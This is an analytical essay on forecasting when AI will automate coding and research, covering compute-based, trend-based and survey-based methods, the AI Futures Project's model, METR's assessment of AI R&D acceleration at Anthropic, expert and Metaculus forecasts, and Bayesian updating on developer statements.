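Developers seem to know their own release dates only a few months ahead, so longer forecasts must rely on other evidence. A forecaster can estimate how much compute an ability needs and when somebody will be able to pay for it. Forecasters can also measure what models can do today and extend the trend, or list the remaining obstacles and judge how much time each will add. Most published forecasts mix these methods. An unsolved research problem affects each method differently, and forecasters can easily leave it out of all three.

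### Forecasts that start from compute

Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known compute-based forecast, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, in 2020 for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much compute it would take to train a model that could transform the economy. Since no such model existed, Cotra took her reference points from biology. She estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 1e15 FLOP per second, which comes to 1e24 FLOP over the first billion seconds of life, or about 32 years. At the high end, she estimated that nervous systems performed about 1e41 FLOP over the course of evolution. Most of her other estimates fell in between.

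Cotra then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, methods would improve and budgets would grow. From these projections, she worked out when a developer could afford each amount of compute. Her median date was about 2050.

Forecasts like this treat an unsolved problem as uncertainty about the compute needed. Someone who expects continual learning to be hard can put more weight on the larger estimates. Cotra also kept a 10% chance that even the evolution estimate was too low. But the method assumes that once there is enough compute, somebody will find a way to use it. If nobody has, the forecast date will pass without the predicted system. The example run of 5e26 FLOP is already 500 times larger than Cotra's lifetime estimate, yet no model learns a job the way a person does. That doesn't refute her forecast, because she gave the lifetime estimate only 5% of the weight.

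Tom Davidson extended the approach in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, AI takes over a growing share of tasks, including AI research, and its earnings pay for more chips. His best guess was that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. Later modelers focus much more on this feedback from AI to AI research.

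### Trends and named obstacles

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend without estimating the compute required. If a model has a 16-hour time horizon and horizons double every four months, a successor will reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, after seven doublings, which take 28 months. Some forecasts predict even faster growth. Naam points out that influential ones imply that by 2027 models will complete tasks that take a person several years.

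The slope of a trend reflects the problems that researchers solved during the period it covers, but it doesn't show whether they will keep solving problems at the same rate. It also doesn't measure any ability that the test doesn't require. METR's tasks, for example, fit into a single session, so time horizons could keep rising for years without any model learning from work it did a month earlier.

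Forecasters can use their judgement to account for a problem that the estimates leave out. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted in Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*, said that many people had lengthened their timelines during 2025 because they saw how uneven AI performance was. He thought AI would need many more practical skills to handle messy real situations, and that real-world inertia would slow the change.

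Deciding how much time to add is difficult. An obstacle that has slowed progress for years has already affected the trend, so adding more time for it counts it twice. Forecasters can allow for obstacles they haven't thought of only by adding some time for surprises in general.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, combines all three methods. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates coding and then AI research within about two years. Its current model forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

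The model previously estimated the date from time horizons alone, which was a weakness because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the date, and each author weights the three and combines the results.

The one with the most weight is coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the engineers at AI companies. The group gives a simple version that comes close to the full model:

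months = d × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and d is the number of months u − 1 takes to double. The formula uses u − 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI isn't helping. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. With those values, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

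The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Months to the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| The Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32, as in the full model | 25 |
| Uplift doubles every 3.6 months | 15 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 |

The bottom two rows use real estimates. The uplift of 4 is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in an April 2026 survey. The uplift of 1.04 is the low end of the results from a METR study. METR thinks those results were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

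Much of the evidence for the doubling time also comes from Anthropic's staff. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would imply a doubling about every two months. The group adjusts this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far above the earlier trend. It argues that staff may exaggerate, but that this would affect the doubling time only if the exaggeration grew over time.

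That argument is weak because the surveys are not comparable. The 1.25 was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the 4 was a geometric mean from a different survey. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic used in an earlier risk report and concluded that it gave little evidence about the overall risk. Its objections included the small sample, the framing of the questions, and the difficulty of estimating one's own uplift. Kokotajlo's five months is more cautious than the survey figure, partly because he defers to colleagues.

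The third method uses revenue. So far, the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it reaches the Automated Coder, then use that figure to estimate the capability required and the date. They expect growth to slow to between 5x and 7x a year.

That may still be too fast. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. But he explains that growth sped up largely because Anthropic, which grew about 10x a year, made up a growing share of the total. Anthropic's revenue grew only 4% in September 2026. At that rate it would grow 1.6x a year, though a single month is weak evidence.

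All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement is only weak evidence, because the forecasters chose the level of uplift, revenue or time horizon that counts as an Automated Coder, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. All three methods also use the same compute projections.

### What the model assumes about a slowdown

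The model assumes that growth in compute will slow. 一色 (2026) reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the December 2025 version added limits from electricity, data centre construction and chip supply. That version's central dates were May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that growth in compute and research staff becomes slower in the later years of the forecast.

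This makes the present build-up especially important. With co-author Brendan Halstead's parameters, the model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Most of the probability therefore falls in the first three and a half years, and the next five add only about 20 points. If the present rush of investment doesn't produce an Automated Coder, the model predicts a much longer wait.

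The authors then adjust the result by judgement. Halstead lowers the two figures to 60% and 80%, mainly to allow for unknown problems. Lifland, another author, adds time for possible mistakes in the model and for a shortage of data, because the model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Halstead also worries that alignment could hold back automation. Poor alignment already reduces today's uplift, so the trend includes part of that effect, but poor alignment could matter more if technical ability improves faster than reliability.

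In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), an article on the minor news site AI Productivity. Their timelines have since become slightly shorter, according to the summer update. Halstead's 60% probability by January 2030 puts his median before that date.

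All these dates assume that progress is as fast as technically possible. They don't include delays from government restrictions or voluntary pauses, so anyone who wants a calendar date has to add those delays.

### Will progress slow from 2027?

Toby Ord wrote in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that RL gains required little additional compute only while RL used little compute to begin with. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts, the next tenfold increase in RL compute takes almost 14 months at the recent growth rate of 4.5x a year in total training compute, and later ones take closer to 18 months.

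The newsletter Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues more broadly that AI grew so fast partly because chip factories, digital text and computerised offices already existed, and that some of these advantages will run out. It says the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. That seems high, because Epoch AI's estimate of a doubling every seven months implies growth by a factor of about 200 by mid-2026. But a smaller overhang would still run out eventually.

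Epoch AI is more optimistic about compute. Its *AI in 2030* projects that large training runs will keep growing until 2030 if investors keep funding them. Growth in Epoch's capabilities index also hasn't slowed, although Ord's forecast doesn't start until 2027.

Forecasters can roughly estimate the effect of slower compute growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use Epoch AI's data to estimate that multiplying training compute by ten adds about 15 ECI points. At that rate, compute growth of 4.5x a year adds 9.8 points a year. If better methods have the same effect as another 3x a year of compute growth, they add 7.1, for a total of 17, somewhat above the 14 that Epoch AI measures. If compute growth fell to 2.3x a year, the total would drop to 12.5, slowing progress by about a quarter.

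This leaves out Ord's main point, that extra RL compute improves models less than extra pretraining compute did. If he is right, each tenfold increase will add fewer than 15 points. It also assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate. They could improve faster if AI does more of the research, or slower if researchers have less compute for experiments.

### Can AI-run research sustain its own acceleration?

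AI can speed up AI research without setting off a runaway process. Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. They reduce the question to three numbers:

r × u × c > 1

- r is how much methods improve in response to research effort. At r = 1, doubling the effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency.
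- u is how much research effort rises with each extra ECI point.
- c is how many ECI points better methods add. It equals 6.5 for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency.

If researchers improve algorithmic efficiency by 10%, the next model scores about 0.6 points higher on ECI. If each point adds 15% to research effort, 0.6 points add roughly 10%, which is just enough to improve efficiency by another 10%, so the process can sustain itself. The gains shrink each round if a point adds less than 15% and grow if it adds more.

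To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues spread the 4x uplift that Anthropic engineers reported over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. At that rate, a 10% improvement in methods would lead to a further 5.6%, then 3.2%, and the gains would eventually fade out. They therefore think the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though they think it was getting stronger.

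As Cunningham and colleagues say, the 4x figure is probably too high, which supports their conclusion. But uncertainty about r could weaken it. They set r to 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs seemed to be growing about 3x a year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency across the whole training process improves 10x a year. With that figure, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below their estimate of 9%. Research inputs may also have grown faster than 3x, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation suggests that their estimate is so close to the threshold that the conclusion depends on poor data.

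Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be temporary. For example, training might depend on two processes that each use half the compute, only one of which AI can improve. Cutting that process's compute by 90% would reduce the total by 45%, making training 1.8 times as efficient. Eliminating its compute entirely would only double the efficiency, and further progress would then depend on improving the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as in making models run faster, and less with new architectures.

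This is also how their model can account for an unsolved problem. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy. AI could keep getting better at optimising benchmarks without finding out how to learn efficiently in a new environment. But a narrow system might discover such a method while optimising something else.

### Would automated researchers run out of experiments?

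Economists and forecasters disagree about how much progress would speed up if AI suddenly gave a company 100 times as much research labour but no extra chips. Some expect an enormous speedup, while others think the new researchers would mostly wait for experiments to finish.

The answer depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, 100 times more labour adds nothing once the chips are busy. If labour can partly replace compute, the gain might follow a formula such as

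research effort = labour^s × compute^(1 − s)

where s is labour's share of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With s at one third, 100 times more labour raises research effort by a factor of 4.6.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other, using data on staff and compute at four AI companies. In their basic model, the two could easily replace each other. When they accounted for frontier experiments getting bigger as models do, they estimated from the same data that labour could hardly replace compute at all. Cunningham and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They suggest that a company give its teams random amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask managers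 how much more they would achieve with twice as much of each.

Those who expect compute to limit progress can point out that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on things other than final training runs. It probably wouldn't have done so if experiments were easy to replace. Hans Gundlach and colleagues also found that some methods help mainly at large scale. Researchers can't fully benefit from those methods without more training compute, and may not even recognise them in small tests.

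The opposing argument is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. They can choose more promising ideas, notice a failing run sooner and make the code more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found so many methods that work at large scale because growing compute gave them a reason to look. If chips became scarce, researchers would look for other methods.

Work that AI does badly can also limit research, so research output doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the amount of code merged. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Discussing this figure in response to a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, one commenter says that his team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

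Some research steps also have to happen in sequence, however many researchers there are. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that this could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI has automated research and development. The AI Futures Project has moved partly toward this view. Its forecasting model now includes the time needed to train a new AI model before a better method can help, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

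### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on this dispute comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3x or as high as 3x.

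The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as being confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It saw no sign that compute, data or a lack of new ideas would seriously limit progress within the next 12 months, though its view of these limits changed several times during the investigation.

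If this is right, experiment compute is not yet stopping AI from speeding up research at Anthropic. But outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public estimate also ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when it includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Epoch AI's index still shows steady growth, perhaps because it covers public models from all developers.

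In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. In Kokotajlo's formula, an uplift of 12 would put the Automated Coder four months away. METR found only a doubling in overall progress. Both figures could be true, because labour is only part of research, but self-reports like these are a poor input for a forecast.

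METR also found one developer's public statement too cautious, saying that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A forecaster who automatically discounts developers' claims about their progress would have underestimated the acceleration even more than the report did.

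### Expert panels and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). In April and May 2026, it asked them about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

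If AGI arrives this century, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The experts put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, so their median implies about a 40% chance, rather than 50%, that it arrives by 2050.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, expect easier milestones much sooner. Its "weakly general AI" question requires a single system that can pass a Turing-style conversation test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics part of an American university entrance exam and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast from about 1,800 people was August 2028. Its question about the first general AI system adds a two-hour adversarial conversation test, harder exams and coding, and the assembly of a complicated model car. The median forecast for that question, from about 1,900 people,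 was October 2032.

| Source | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

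The table spans more than 20 years, but its six rows cover four different milestones. An AI could replace every software engineer at a company and still be unable to build a model car or outperform lawyers. Part of the weakly general AI question refers to a conversation contest that no longer runs, so someone would have to arrange the test before a system could pass it.

Readers can't tell from a panel's median forecast whether its members relied on developers' statements. Modelers do name their sources. The AI Futures Project uses Anthropic's surveys and revenue. Cunningham and colleagues' list of the best evidence for acceleration includes self-reported uplift at Anthropic, OpenAI's figure for coding agents, and a prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Panel members can read the same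 statements, so anyone who averages Clark's prediction with these forecasts may be counting some of his information twice.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have often underestimated benchmark scores. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 within two years, and in 2026 published the post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

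Forecasts of AI's effect on research have been wrong in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast. Its authors estimate that reality has moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on what they count, and they have lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when they published the scenario. They dropped some older predictions from the latest comparison, so the figure covers only part of the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, earlier than Kokotajlo's own median forecast from April. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

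Readers also took the 2027 date more literally than its authors did. Lifland said in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the scenario roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. A median leaves half the probability for later dates, and Kokotajlo's had already moved later by the time they published. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, claimed in November 2025 that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Five months later, Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder, a lower bar than AGI, by mid-2028. But his date can move by a year and a half in a single quarter, so it is weak evidence for either side.

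The group's previous model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. Lifland pushed his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown problems. He now thinks 2030 was closer to the truth, but this can't be confirmed until the milestone arrives or both dates have passed.

### How far one statement should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer will release its next model within six months. The developer then says the model is coming "soon". The forecaster believes it would say this 80% of the time if the release were near, and 40% of the time if it were not, because it also wants to impress investors. The new probability is

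(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 67%

The statement is twice as likely if the release is near, so it doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1. With a prior of 20%, the same statement would raise the probability only to 33%. If the developer says nothing, the probability falls from 50% to 25%, because a developer would stay silent only 20% of the time if a release were near, compared with 60% otherwise.

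A more specific claim can move the forecast further. If a developer would say "within weeks" 60% of the time when the release is near and only 2% of the time when it isn't, the statement raises the odds thirtyfold, which takes a 50% forecast to 97%. A chief executive who says every year that AGI is a few years away is about as likely to say so whether or not it's true, so hearing it again should barely change the forecast. If one executive's claim has doubled the odds, from 50% to 67%, and a second executive only repeats it, the forecaster shouldn't double them again. Treating the two claims as independent would raise the forecast to 80% without any new information.

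The 40% is the hardest number to estimate. It measures how often a developer makes such claims when no release is near, so estimating it requires counting the months without claims as well. The record of past statements shows only how often claims came true. Nobody has published the fuller count, so the 80% and 40% are guesses. They are still useful because a forecaster who disagrees with the 67% has to say which number is wrong.

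### What a six-week delay changes

Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run is a different kind of statement, because it reports a decision instead of predicting a date. Suppose time horizons double every four months, or about 122 days. Six weeks is 42 days, or 0.345 of a doubling. If all progress stops for that long, the level expected on any later date falls by a factor of

2^0.345 = 1.27

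A forecast of a 100-hour time horizon would fall to 79 hours. If half of progress continues during the delay, the forecast is divided by 1.13 and falls to 89 hours. If all progress stopped for 13 weeks, the longest delay that "November to January" allows, the forecast would be divided by 1.68.

Anthropic hasn't stopped its other research, so the true factor should be below 1.27. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, puts it much lower. The AI Futures Project's model predicts that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which corresponds to a factor of 1.01 to 1.02. Amodei, by contrast, says that continuing research will recover some of the lost time but far from all of it.

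Amodei and Lifland may be measuring different things, since Amodei is describing Anthropic's schedule and Lifland is describing when much more advanced AI will arrive. Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Even so, a delay of two to three days means recovering about 94% of the six weeks. That requires smaller experiments and existing models to do nearly everything the postponed run would have done for research.

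In Lifland's model, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period has a bigger effect. If the company applied it to every new model until AI had taken over research, fully automated AI research would arrive about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from very wide ranges.

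A smooth curve predicts capability poorly in any particular week, because capability jumps when a developer finishes a model. The delay changes little for users until the day the new model would have been ready. For the next six weeks they have the previous generation, and the gap could be far larger than a factor of 1.27. Most of that gap closes at once when the new model is ready. The delay also applies to only one company, so if OpenAI has the best model that month, a forecast of the best model available anywhere shouldn't change.
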